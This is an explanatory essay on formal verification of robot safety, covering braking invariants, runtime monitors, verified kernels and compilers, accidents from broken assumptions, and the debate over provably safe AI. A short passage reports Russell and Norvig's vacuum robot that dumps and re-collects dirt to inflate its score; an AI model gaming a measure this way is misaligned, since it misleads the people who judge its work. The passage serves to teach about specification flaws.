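The delivery robot's contact requirement is passive safety, which permits the robot to stop in a doorway right in front of a nurse who is pushing a bed and can't stop in time. Passive friendly safety requires the robot to leave extra room for the nurse to react and brake. If the bed moves at 1 metre per second, the nurse takes half a second to react, and the bed then slows by 1 metre per second every second, she needs 1 metre. The theorem guarantees that the nurse can stop in time if she brakes.

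The invariant for passive safety is that the robot is at rest or its gap to every obstacle exceeds v²/(2b) + Vv/b, where v is the robot's speed, b is its braking power and V is the obstacles' maximum speed. The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is the farthest an obstacle can travel while the robot brakes. During braking, the required gap shrinks at least as fast as the actual gap, so the invariant stays true. Acceleration can break the invariant, so the controller has to check the clearance before accelerating.

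When a robot moves along a curve, the obvious formula for its position uses sines and cosines, which can make the arithmetic undecidable. The team instead described the robot's direction by two numbers, x and y, which change at the rates −ωy and ωx when the robot turns at the rate ω (omega). The proof requires x² + y² to stay equal to 1. The prover can establish this without solving any equations, because the rate of change of x² + y² is 2x(−ωy) + 2y(ωx) = 0.

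KeYmaera carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically. The researchers supplied the invariants, which they call crucial, and most of the other manual steps simplified arithmetic. The percentage therefore overstates the prover's independence. Somebody has to understand why the robot is safe to find the invariant, and the block-clearing prover needed the same kind of help.

A robot that never moves satisfies passive safety, so the team also proved that a safe robot can reach a goal. In an empty lane, the robot always stops inside a target zone before a deadline, as long as the deadline is achievable and the zone is wide enough for the approach speed. For a crossing with one other vehicle, they assumed that the other vehicle never drops below a minimum speed, because otherwise it could block the crossing forever. That assumption would be hard to defend in a hospital, where an empty bed may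 be left in a corridor for hours.

### How much clearance the robot needs

Before the robot accelerates, it has to allow for the worst that can happen until it can next brake. In the worst case, it is moving at speed v, accelerates at A for a whole cycle ε and then brakes at b, while a person walks straight towards it at speed V.

1. During the cycle, the robot covers vε + Aε²/2 and the person covers Vε. The robot's speed is then v + Aε.
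2. Braking takes (v + Aε)/b. In that time the robot covers (v + Aε)²/(2b) and the person covers V(v + Aε)/b.

Adding the four distances and rearranging gives the clearance in the verified controller:

v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V)).

The terms v²/(2b) + Vv/b are the gap from the invariant, and the rest allows for one cycle of acceleration. The delivery robot's gatekeeper in the previous section used the special case A = 0, b = 1, V = 1.5 and ε = 0.3, which gives v²/2 + 1.8v + 0.45.

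Now let the robot and the person both move at 1 metre per second, with A = 1 metre per second squared and ε = 0.1 seconds. The brakes can slow the robot at 2 metres per second squared on a dry floor but only 1.2 on a wet one.

| | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Gap lost during the cycle | 0.21 m | 0.21 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.30 m | 0.50 m |
| Person's walk while the robot brakes | 0.55 m | 0.92 m |
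| Clearance needed | 1.06 m | 1.63 m |

Suppose the designers used the braking figure for a dry floor, and the person is 1.1 metres away. The controller lets the robot accelerate. If the floor is dry, the robot stops with 4 centimetres to spare. If the floor is wet from mopping, the robot hits the person about half a second after it starts braking, while still moving at 0.5 metres per second. The proof is still valid, because it applies only to robots that can brake at 2 metres per second squared.

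Designers who expect wet floors can include them in the model. *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer, 2013) verifies a version in which the brakes may lose strength, down to a fraction that the designers know in advance. With a fraction of 0.6, the robot has to keep a clearance of 1.63 metres, even on dry floors, or slow to about 0.67 metres per second to keep the clearance at 1.06 metres. Spilt hand gel may still reduce the braking more than the designers expected.

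The proof treats the robot as a point, so designers have to add the robot's size to the size of every obstacle. If the robot may misjudge its position by 10 centimetres, the required clearance grows by 10 centimetres. Each addition makes the theorem apply to more hospitals but leaves fewer corridors where the robot can drive at full speed.

### Checking the model while the robot drives

Mitsch and Platzer (2016) observe that any model "necessarily deviates from the real world", so their method, ModelPlex, turns a verified hybrid program into a runtime monitor for the robot and its surroundings.

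The hybrid program is unsuitable as a monitor because it contains open choices and differential equations. At design time, ModelPlex therefore works out which values the model allows after each step, given the values before it, and expresses this as a condition in ordinary arithmetic. KeYmaera X proves that any values that meet the condition fit the model. While the robot drives, the monitor only has to evaluate the condition with the latest values.

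The main condition on the corridor robot's controller is that it must set the new speed to 0 unless d ≥ εV, in which case it may choose any speed between 0 and V. It must also leave the distance reading unchanged. As with the gatekeeper, the controller itself does not have to be proved correct. If it chooses a disallowed speed, the monitor substitutes a verified fallback, which here is stopping.

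Another monitor compares successive sensor readings with the model of the surroundings. If the robot's top speed is 0.5 metres per second and each cycle lasts 0.1 seconds, its distance to a stationary obstacle can shrink by at most 5 centimetres per cycle. If the measured distance shrinks by 10 centimetres, either the obstacle is moving or a sensor is wrong, and the proof no longer applies. The monitor can correct the controller but can't control the obstacle, so it signals an error.

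### From the model to machine code

A verified model may still lose its guarantee when programmers turn it into software. The model uses exact real numbers, for example, whereas a processor can't store even 0.1 exactly in binary. Bohrer and colleagues built VeriPhy to carry the guarantee through to the code that the processor runs:

1. KeYmaera X proves the model safe.
2. ModelPlex generates the monitors and combines them with the fallback.
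3. VeriPhy replaces each real number with an interval that certainly contains it. If the intervals are too wide to show that d ≥ εV, the robot uses the fallback.
4. CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, translates the result into machine code.

The team verified a separate proof checker in the proof assistant Isabelle to guard against an error in KeYmaera X. They also ran the finished controller on commodity robot hardware.

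The trusted base, small for such a long chain, includes the cores of two proof assistants (about 12,000 lines in all), a parser that the team wrote by hand, and the software that settles statements about real numbers. Something also has to stop the untrusted controller from overwriting the monitor's memory. The final theorem covers only surroundings that fit the model. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, later work by the group supports a wider range of models and makes the method more robust.

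### When an assumption has already failed

The usefulness of an error signal depends on when it comes. Suppose the model assumes that nobody moves faster than 1 metre per second, and the sensor detects a porter running towards the robot at 3 metres per second from 5 metres away. On a dry floor the robot can stop within 0.65 seconds, even if it has to finish a cycle of acceleration first. The porter is then still more than 2.5 metres away, so the robot has detected the violation early enough for the fallback to work.

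The wet floor is harder because the robot may discover that its brakes are weak only when it needs them. The monitor's reading is correct, but by then the robot no longer has enough distance to stop. It can sound an alarm, keep braking, and drive more slowly for the rest of the shift. It could test its brakes earlier on an empty stretch of each corridor, but the floor may be wet only round the next corner.

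A monitor can also miss a failure. If a sensor doesn't register a glass door and keeps returning the distance to the wall behind it, successive readings still fit the model. The monitor only checks for that fit, so it needs a different kind of sensor, or a bumper, to detect the door.

Mitsch and colleagues suggest stopping after a mismatch "to avoid actively running into obstacles". This is usually the best choice for a slow robot on wheels. But the proof that stopping is safe relies on the same model, so after a mismatch the proof no longer applies, and stopping is only probably the safest choice.

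### Other verified robots

*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) surveys papers from 2007 to 2018 on machines including pilotless aircraft, underwater vehicles, football robots and foraging swarms. *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers used theorem provers much less often than model checkers, and attributes this to the expertise that provers require. Azaiez and colleagues found a similar balance in a later review.

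Each theorem is much narrower than the list of machines suggests. Yanni Kouskoulas and colleagues analysed a surgical robot that pushes back when the surgeon steers the tool towards a protected region. They found that its control algorithm was unsafe and designed a new one. KeYmaera's *Case Study* describes a machine-checked proof that the new algorithm is safe for all possible inputs, which include every movement of the surgeon's hand. The proof doesn't guarantee safety if somebody marked the protected region 2 millimetres off on the scan.

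Albert Rizaldi and colleagues used Isabelle to formalise German traffic rules for overtaking and produced a verified checker that tests whether a car's recorded movements obeyed them. An investigator could use it after an accident, provided the recording is accurate. Marie Farrell and colleagues used Dafny to verify an algorithm that chooses where a robot arm should grip a piece of space debris. The algorithm works on points measured by a camera, and a correct choice among those points doesn't guarantee that the gripper will hold the debris.

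Even proofs about the same algorithm may not combine directly into one theorem. Mitsch and colleagues point out that another team had proved in Isabelle that a C program correctly implements the dynamic window algorithm, but had argued only on paper that the algorithm keeps a moving robot safe. Mitsch and colleagues proved the algorithm safe but didn't verify the C program. The two results complement each other, but combining them would require a proof that both teams formalised the same algorithm.

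Narrow models can still expose many mistakes. Luckcuck cites a study of 33 bugs from a robot's field test. Researchers could reproduce all but one of them in a crude simulation, which suggests that many robot failures come from software faults that show up even in simplified surroundings. A proof about a simple model could rule out some of these faults before the robot leaves the laboratory.

Writing the model takes expertise too, and language models have begun to help with it. In *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (2025), Aditi Kabra and colleagues asked language models to write models of 20 undergraduate physics problems about moving objects, using an extension of Platzer's logic. The best result was 70% of the problems solved in at least one of five attempts. Newer systems would probably do better. But a physics problem includes all the figures it needs, while for a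 real robot someone has to measure them, such as how well it brakes on a hospital floor.

### What safety standards require

Robot safety standards require a risk assessment, but generally not a mathematical proof. The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and reduces each risk to an acceptable level. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. ISO 13482 covers robots that give personal care.

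Some of the required calculations closely resemble the proofs. Designers of an industrial robot that avoids people by keeping its distance have to add up how far the person and the robot can move while the robot reacts and stops, plus allowances for errors in measuring their positions. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the designers assume 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, the clearance in the dry-floor example rises from 1.06 to 1.45 metres, before any allowance for measurement errors.

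The standards also permit behaviour that the contact requirement forbids. A moving robot may touch a person if the force and pressure stay below limits that depend on the part of the body. A manufacturer could therefore comply with the standards while violating ψ. A hospital that asks for a "safe" robot has to decide whether it means one that meets the standards or one that satisfies ψ.

The standards deal with broken parts more directly than the proofs do. A robot's safety functions, such as its protective stop, must typically meet "performance level d", which means that each function fails dangerously less than once in a million hours on average. If a hospital group runs 500 robots for 2,000 hours a year each, this requirement still allows almost one such failure a year, though a failure injures somebody only if a person is in the way. The theorem about the ground robot gives no failure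 rate, because its model assumes that the brakes always work.

A manufacturer may still use a proof as part of its evidence. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, has four levels of integrity. It recommends formal methods at levels 2 and 3 and highly recommends them at level 4. Performance level d corresponds roughly to level 2, so most robot makers can rely on reviews and tests.

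Other standards concern harms that are hard to express in a formula. Luckcuck describes BS 8611, a British standard under which designers assess "ethical hazards", meaning anything likely to damage psychological, social or environmental well-being. A delivery robot that frightens confused patients at night could be such a hazard even if it never touches anybody.

Cutting the power is a common way to stop a machine in an emergency, but it can make a robot that balances on two legs fall on somebody. In 2025, an ISO group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright.

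## Why can verified software still produce wrong behaviour?

A robot's controller depends on a compiler, which turns its source code into instructions for the processor, and an operating system, which decides when those instructions run and which parts of memory they can access. A mistake in either could make the robot drive into a patient even if the controller is correct. Researchers have verified an operating system kernel and a compiler, and both have excellent records, but the proofs cover less than a buyer might expect from the word "verified".

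### What the theorems about seL4 and CompCert say

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that contains only the functions that need full control of the machine, such as sharing out memory and passing messages between programs. Device drivers and everything else run outside it as ordinary programs. A delivery robot could therefore run its brake controller and its speech software on one processor. If the speech software went wrong, seL4 would stop it from overwriting the brake controller's memory.

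The main theorem is that the kernel's C code, roughly 10,000 lines, does only what its specification allows. The proof shows that whenever the code can go from one state to another, the specification allows a matching transition. For some processors, seL4's developers have also proved that the machine code matches the C code. Further security theorems show that a program can't change data without permission, block other programs' access to resources or learn their secrets.

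The project's own account, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, lists what the developers took for granted. Its main items, with invented failures for the delivery robot, are:

| Assumption | How it might fail in the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of handwritten assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct | The kernel restores the wrong values when it switches between programs |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel correctly | The robot begins its shift with the wrong memory permissions |
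| The hardware works as described, and nobody has tampered with it | The processor overheats |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly | The brake controller reads an old distance |
| Devices that write directly to memory don't misbehave | The camera writes a picture over part of the kernel |
| Secrets can leak only through channels in the model | One program infers a door code from how long another program takes |

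The developers know that the last assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing. The theorem about secrets therefore covers only the channels in the model. They also identify a weaker part of the proof, which deals with how the kernel accesses its own memory. This part relies on a list of conditions that people wrote, and the proof checker can't verify that the list is complete.

The original proof, reported by Klein (2009), also assumed that the compiler was correct. That assumption is no longer needed on supported processors, where an automatic tool compares the compiler's output with the C code. The developers think that further work could in theory remove the remaining software assumptions too. They add that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that even with a proof "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

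According to seL4's developers, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since they completed the proof in 2009. Over the same period, they found small defects in every category the proof doesn't cover, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware. This is strong evidence that the proof rules out the errors it is supposed to rule out. But a functional correctness defect is a difference between the code and the specification, so unwelcome behaviour that the specification permits doesn't count as one.

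CompCert is a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues. Its correctness theorem is, roughly, that if CompCert accepts a program whose meaning the C language defines, the resulting assembly code behaves in a way that the C program allows. If the programmer wrote "speed up" instead of "brake", the assembly code will contain the same mistake.

In 2011, researchers tested CompCert with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Csmith found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's verified middle stages after about six years of processor time.

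### Hackers against a verified helicopter

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) put software of this kind into vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that at the start, a "red team" of professional hackers had six weeks with the vehicles, their documents and their source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. The hackers could connect to a quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

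Researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They proved three properties of the whole system:

- It is memory safe, which excludes attacks that make a program read or write memory it shouldn't.
- It discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- If a well-formed message with valid credentials reaches the quadcopter, the motor controller eventually acts on it.

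The red team spent another six weeks on the new version, again with the source code, and couldn't break in.

The programme's larger aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two optional pilots. Its mission computer ran seL4 with two partitions. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that one contained the security-critical code and the other ran the camera software on Linux. According to DARPA, the red team first tried to break into the new software from outside and failed. It then received full control of the camera's partition, but it could neither get into the other partition nor disrupt the helicopter. DARPA repeated the test in flight with two test pilots on board, and the red team failed again.

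Few claims about verified software have been tested by such determined attackers, and the seL4 partitions behaved exactly as proved. But the theorems are about intruders. Fisher and colleagues assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access. An attacker could still jam the radio, because the third property covers only messages that arrive. And if the legitimate operator mistakenly ordered the quadcopter to fly into a crowd, the same property would guarantee that the motors acted on the order.

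### Errors in the trusted base

The trusted base of a proof includes the formal descriptions that the proof starts from, such as the description of the processor. The Csmith tests exposed a gap in CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. For one program, CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction has only 16 bits for that number and can't hold anything below −32,768. The description didn't include this limit, so the proof allowed the instruction.

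The damage was small because the assembler, an unverified program that runs after the compiler, rejected the instruction. CompCert's developers had expected it to catch such numbers. A different assembler might have silently cut the number to 16 bits, and the program would then have used the wrong part of memory even though every step of CompCert's proof was valid.

### The join between verified and unverified code

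Verified code depends on inputs from outside it. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several servers keep copies of the same data. The servers follow a protocol to agree on the data, and proofs show that the protocol works even when, for example, messages arrive in the wrong order.

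The team found 16 bugs through code review and testing. Some crashed servers, and others gave users wrong results. *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Faria, 2017), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes the study's finding that none of the bugs was in the protocols, although the team had spent more than eight months looking specifically for protocol bugs. The bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, and the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.

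A faulty tool can cause more trouble than a faulty shim, because it undermines the proof itself. IronFleet's build tool could report that a program had passed verification when the prover had crashed. A gatekeeper's software therefore has to treat a missing answer, a crash or an unreadable answer as a refusal.

Specifications for how two systems interact can also be too weak. MIT's lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* give the example of whether a system carries out each request at most once. Suppose the hospital's server asks the delivery robot for a dose of morphine, gets no reply because the wireless network drops out, and asks again. If the robot's specification requires only that every request end in a delivery, two deliveries satisfy it. The patient could be seriously harmed if the nurse on the next shift gives the second dose without knowing about the first.

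Sixteen bugs in three research systems don't give a general failure rate, but testers can use them to decide where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit for testing the interfaces between verified and unverified components, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. The proofs had therefore reduced the work of testing, because testers could concentrate on a small part of each system.

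### Hardware and sensors

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

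Nobody had proved MCAS correct in a theorem prover, but such a proof would not have saved the aircraft. It would have shown that MCAS pushes the nose down whenever the sensor's angle reading is too high, which is what MCAS did. A proof about the aircraft's actual angle would have had to assume that the sensor was right. Writing down that assumption might have helped, because an engineer who saw how much depended on one sensor could have asked for its reading to be compared with the other sensor's.

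An attacker can also make hardware violate a proof's assumptions. In 2014 researchers described an attack, now known as Rowhammer, in which a program reads the same rows of a memory chip many thousands of times. This can flip bits in neighbouring rows that the program has no permission to change. seL4's integrity theorem rules out such changes only if the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. If untrusted software runs on the same chip, a robot's designers therefore can't always treat hardware faults as rare accidents with a known rate.

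### A wet runway in Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw. Its software was designed to prevent the braking systems from coming on in the air. It allowed reverse thrust only when both main legs of the undercarriage carried weight. It raised the spoilers, panels on the wings that help an aircraft stop, only when both legs carried weight or the wheels were turning fast.

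The pilots landed on the right leg first because they expected a crosswind. The wheels slid on a film of water and didn't spin up quickly, and the left leg touched the ground about nine seconds after the right. For most of that time the aircraft was on the runway without its spoilers or reverse thrust. It ran off the far end and hit an embankment, and two people died. The aircraft was also landing unusually fast, with an unexpected tailwind, so the software was only part of the cause.

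The software behaved as its designers had specified. They had assumed that an aircraft on the ground either has weight on both legs or has fast-turning wheels, which is true of nearly all landings. The robot that hits a person on a freshly mopped floor despite a valid proof about its brakes is a similar case, but its designers had a wrong number, while the conditions in Warsaw left out a situation. A larger safety margin would help with the wrong number but not with a landing that the designers hadn't thought of.

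### The vacuum cleaner that makes a mess

Even if everything so far is in order, the requirement may be wrong. In their textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner judged by how much dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. The robot can score well by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. If the room contains 200 grams of dirt and the robot picks all of it up ten times, its score is 2 kilograms.

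A prover could correctly establish that no other behaviour scores higher on the measure the owner wrote. Russell and Norvig recommend measuring what one actually wants in the environment, such as a clean floor, instead of how one thinks the robot should behave. This is good advice, but a robot scored on whether the floor is clean at every moment could do best by shutting everybody out of the room.

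Developers of verified software therefore still run tests. seL4's developers test verified code to find out whether it does what they intended, which may differ from what the specification says. A prover can help too. If the vacuum cleaner's owner asked it to prove that the robot never puts dirt on the floor, the proof would fail, and the failed attempt might reveal the trick. But she has to think of asking, and she is more likely to do so after seeing a robot dump dirt.

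### Does a proof ever reach the machine?

Some philosophers have argued that these failures all arise because a proof is always about a description. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, made this case in 1985 when discussing whether software could start a nuclear war by accident. He opened with the example of an early-warning station at Thule in Greenland, which reported on 5 October 1960 that many Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The radar had detected its own signals reflected by the rising moon, which the designers hadn't considered. The officers on duty doubted the warning partly because the Soviet leader was in New York at the time.

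According to Smith, a correctness proof compares two descriptions, the specification and the program. Both depend on a model that divides the world into certain objects and ignores the rest. A model of the sky, for example, might contain missiles and aircraft but no moon. The proof does not establish how well the model fits the world, but the computer acts on the world itself, including everything the model leaves out.

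This shows that "proved correct" can't mean "does what people want", but not that models are usually bad. Engineers have tested some models, such as the equations for a braking trolley, against the real world for centuries.

In 1988, James Fetzer distinguished between a program as an abstract structure and as a cause of events in a physical machine. One can prove that a program adds two numbers correctly on an abstract machine, which obeys its rules by definition. Whether a physical computer will add them correctly depends on its electronics, and people can find out only by observation. Fetzer concluded that, even in theory, no generally applicable method could guarantee with complete reliability how programs perform.

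Ten computer scientists wrote an angry letter to the journal, complaining among other things that Fetzer had attacked a caricature of verification. The complaint had some merit, since few researchers claimed complete reliability for physical machines. But his distinction is sound, and the developers of seL4 now make much the same distinction in their documentation. The words "completely reliable" in Fetzer's conclusion can mislead, because a proof that removes most of the ways a brake controller can fail is worth having even if it can't remove the risk of a broken wire.

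Bringsjord, who wants robots to prove that their actions are permissible, defended program verification in 2015. He accepted that physical causes are messy but argued that Fetzer's position refutes itself. The brains and computers that check arguments are physical too, so if the possibility of a physical error is enough to reject a verified program, it is also enough to reject Fetzer's argument. Bringsjord compared him to somebody who uses a rule of inference to argue that the same rule is invalid.

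Fetzer could reply that his argument only has to be probably right, but then a verified program may be probably right as well, and engineers need no more than that. So Bringsjord has a good answer to anyone who trusts proofs on paper but rejects them for programs. But he doesn't supply the missing connection between a program and a robot's brakes.

### Can anybody build the world model?

The same disagreement arose again in 2024. Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed safety proofs for drones and DNA synthesisers, and Dalrymple and colleagues had described a framework with a world model, a specification and a verifier. Andrew Dickson argued that neither proposal would give strong guarantees against the main dangers from AI in the near term.

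Dickson used the 2021 landing of NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars as a comparison. Engineers had verified properties of the lander's software, but not the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from roughly 50% to 40%.

Dickson's main arguments are about models and data:

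- Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a prover could use. Models of complicated surroundings are approximations, so any guarantee is at best about an approximation and holds for a short time.
- Many serious dangers involve human bodies and minds. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.
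- A perfect model would still need accurate data about the starting state. Researchers at Google needed years, and 1.4 petabytes of storage, to map about a millionth of a human brain.
- A hospital that receives a proof about a machine can't easily tell whether the machine in front of it is the one in the proof. Somebody may have changed a part or made a mistake in the factory.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that if a safety proof depends on a world model, "you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody now has to show that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather they spent that time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen. He likes formal verification as one method among several,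 but objects to papers that promise too much.

In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro agreed with most of the specific points but concluded that people can design systems that are easy to verify, instead of having to verify whatever system they happen to find. Engineers already do something similar with bridges, using design rules, tables of material properties and a good idea of when their equations apply, and bridges very rarely fall down. Engineers could write these rules in a language such as Lean, and a small checker could then confirm that a design follows them.

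Critics answered that design rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. Somebody who wanted it to collapse could look for a design that follows every rule and still falls down. Omohundro accepted that current engineering practice isn't robust against such an opponent, and saw this as a reason for stricter models. But somebody still has to discover what the present rules leave out, and a proof that a design follows those rules can't reveal what is missing.

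Omohundro's answer about DNA was stronger. Dickson had described a proof that a given sequence is harmless to people, which might require a simulation of the whole body. Omohundro wants to prove something much narrower, that a synthesiser would make a sequence only if it carried a valid digital signature from an organisation that had approved it. The proof would cover signatures and locks, and biologists would still have to decide what to approve. They might approve something dangerous, but the machine couldn't make the smallpox virus for anybody who typed in its sequence.

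The two sides also disagree about the value of probabilistic guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a guarantee that limits the chance of failure without reducing it to zero, and Omohundro says that nobody can prevent all physical failures but engineers can bound how often they occur. Dickson doubts that this helps with the worst dangers, because if a synthesiser produces a weapon 1% of the time, an attacker only has to keep trying. He also suspects that a guarantee with 50% confidence would take nearly as much modelling as one close to 100%.

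In *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, Omohundro (2024) asked colleagues what he should explain better. The mathematician Jobst Heitzig replied with a friendlier version of Smith's point. He wrote that "one can only ever prove anything about a formal model", so it is unclear what the proof guarantees. Heitzig also doubted that probabilities suit human behaviour, and suggested planning for the worst possible case instead. The theorems about braking already cover the worst case, since they assume only a limit on how fast people move.

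That weakens Dickson's argument about data. A prover that covers every position within 10 centimetres of the measured one needs neither the exact position nor a map of the visitor's brain. For the same reason, the long argument between Omohundro and his critics about whether physicists have a complete theory of everyday matter has little bearing on robots. Engineers measure a robot's stopping distance, rather than deriving it from particle physics, and add a margin.

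Events since 2024 have settled only part of the dispute. AI systems had solved open research problems in mathematics by late 2026, as Omohundro's side expected, but Dickson had already granted that AI would help with the proofs. His doubts were about models, data and specifications, where the evidence is thinner. The language models that formalised undergraduate physics problems in 2025 didn't have to measure anything, and Ammann's expectation that trust will concentrate in specifications and assumptions is close to Hatfield-Dodds's complaint. ARIA dropped its second round of projects on physical systems mainly for other reasons, so that decision doesn't show the models were impossible to build.

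### Fifty newtons

The dispute differs between requirements. A hospital buying a robot arm to hand things to patients might consider two requirements: "the arm never presses on a patient with more than 50 newtons" (roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram bag of rice) and "the robot never harms a patient".

The first requirement involves very little biology. Suppose the moving part of the arm has a mass m of 4 kilograms. Its hand has a soft pad that acts like a spring of stiffness k = 10,000 newtons per metre, so each millimetre of compression takes 10 newtons. A limiter keeps the motor's push at the hand, F, to at most 10 newtons. The hand, moving at speed v, touches a patient's forearm that is resting on the bed.

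The force is greatest when the pad has stopped the arm. If the pad is then compressed by x, its stored energy, ½kx², equals the arm's original energy of motion, ½mv², plus the work done by the motor, Fx. Solving for x and multiplying by k gives the greatest force:

F + √(F² + kmv²).

At 0.19 metres per second this is about 49 newtons. Energy is conserved throughout the contact, so the proof doesn't need to simulate it moment by moment. Omohundro used a weight on a spring to make this point against critics who thought a proof had to predict a system's whole future. The calculation treats the forearm as rigid, which is cautious because soft tissue would reduce the force.

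Here Omohundro's strategy works well. The designers choose a pad, a limiter and a low speed so that the proof is easy. But the result still depends on φ:

| Situation at 0.19 m/s | Greatest force |
|---|---|
| As designed | 49 N |
| The hand is holding a 2 kg tray | 58 N |
| A cleaner has removed the pad, leaving a contact with a stiffness of 75,000 N/m | 115 N |
| The patient swings the forearm at the hand at 0.5 m/s and keeps it moving | 148 N |

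The designers can account for the tray by assuming a larger mass and moving the arm more slowly. They can fit a switch that stops the arm when the pad is missing, although the switch can also fail. These are small examples of Dickson's question about whether the real machine matches the one in the proof. The swinging forearm is partly a specification problem, because the hospital has to decide whether a force counts if the patient caused most of it.

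The guarantee is still not absolute, but the remaining doubts are about ordinary engineering questions that a laboratory can test, such as how often limiters fail and how pads age. These measurements, together with the proof, could support a claim such as "the force exceeds 50 newtons less than once in ten million contacts". Dickson's suspicion that a weaker guarantee needs almost as much modelling as a perfect one is wrong in this case.

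To get from a proof that a robot's hand never presses with more than 50 newtons to a proof that it does no harm, the prover needs an axiom that 50 newtons never injures anybody. That axiom is false if the hand presses on an eye or a fresh surgical wound. The designers could lower the limit to 5 newtons, but then the hand couldn't steady a patient who is about to fall. A robot that lifts patients can't even meet the original limit, because lifting a 70-kilogram person takes about 690 newtons.

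Most of the ways the robot could harm a patient don't involve force. It could hand over a drug that the patient is allergic to, carry an infection between beds, frighten someone with dementia, or do nothing while a patient chokes. The designers can write a narrower requirement for many of these, such as "the arm never offers a drug that the patient's record lists as an allergy", and prove that the robot's software meets it.

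The designers can't prove that the list of narrow requirements is complete, because "harm" has no formal definition to compare the list with. Conservative bounds don't help with a danger that nobody has listed. So Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds are right about this requirement, and the designers would have to draw up the list using the threat modelling that Hatfield-Dodds recommends. Nurses are likely to find some of the missing items first, and a prover can start on each one only after somebody has reported it and written it down.

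## What can be proved when the robot's behaviour is learned?

A prover checks a program against a written requirement, and the programs so far consisted of rules that people wrote, such as "brake if the gap is less than 2.75 metres". A neural network is mostly a large table of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusted during training until the network's outputs matched a set of examples. No line in the table gives the distance at which the robot should brake. The proofs about ground robots depended on engineers who knew why the robot was safe and could supply an invariant, but nobody has that knowledge for a large network.

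The requirement can also be hard to state formally. To prove that a neural network recognises every pedestrian in its camera images, somebody would have to define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Nobody has such a definition, and if a program could apply one, the robot could use that program instead of the network. "Patient in pain" is even harder to define, because two nurses may disagree about the same face. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, notes that formal verification often can't handle properties of this kind because they have no analytical form.

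Researchers therefore usually prove something narrower, called local robustness. They take one photograph that a person has labelled "pedestrian" and prove that changing every pixel by up to a small amount never changes the network's answer. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If each can go up or down by one brightness level or stay the same, the proof covers about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ pictures. These all look alike to a person, and they generally don't include one of the same pedestrian a step further to the left.

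### Two units and an interval

Many networks are built from units called ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU returns its input if the input is positive, and 0 otherwise. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use a tiny network with two of them as an example:

- h₁ = ReLU(x)
- h₂ = ReLU(−x)
- y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose x is a person's position in metres to the right of the robot's centre line, with negative numbers for the left. The output y is then the person's sideways distance. The requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Testing can't cover every value of x, but a verifier can push the whole interval through the network:

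1. x is between −1 and 1, and so is −x.
2. h₁ and h₂ are therefore each between 0 and 1.
3. y is therefore between 0 and 2.

This doesn't prove the requirement, although y never exceeds 1. The bound is loose because the calculation allows h₁ and h₂ to be 1 at the same time, which would put the person on both sides of the robot. In a deep network, every layer starts from the loose bounds of the layer before, so the final interval can be too wide to be useful.

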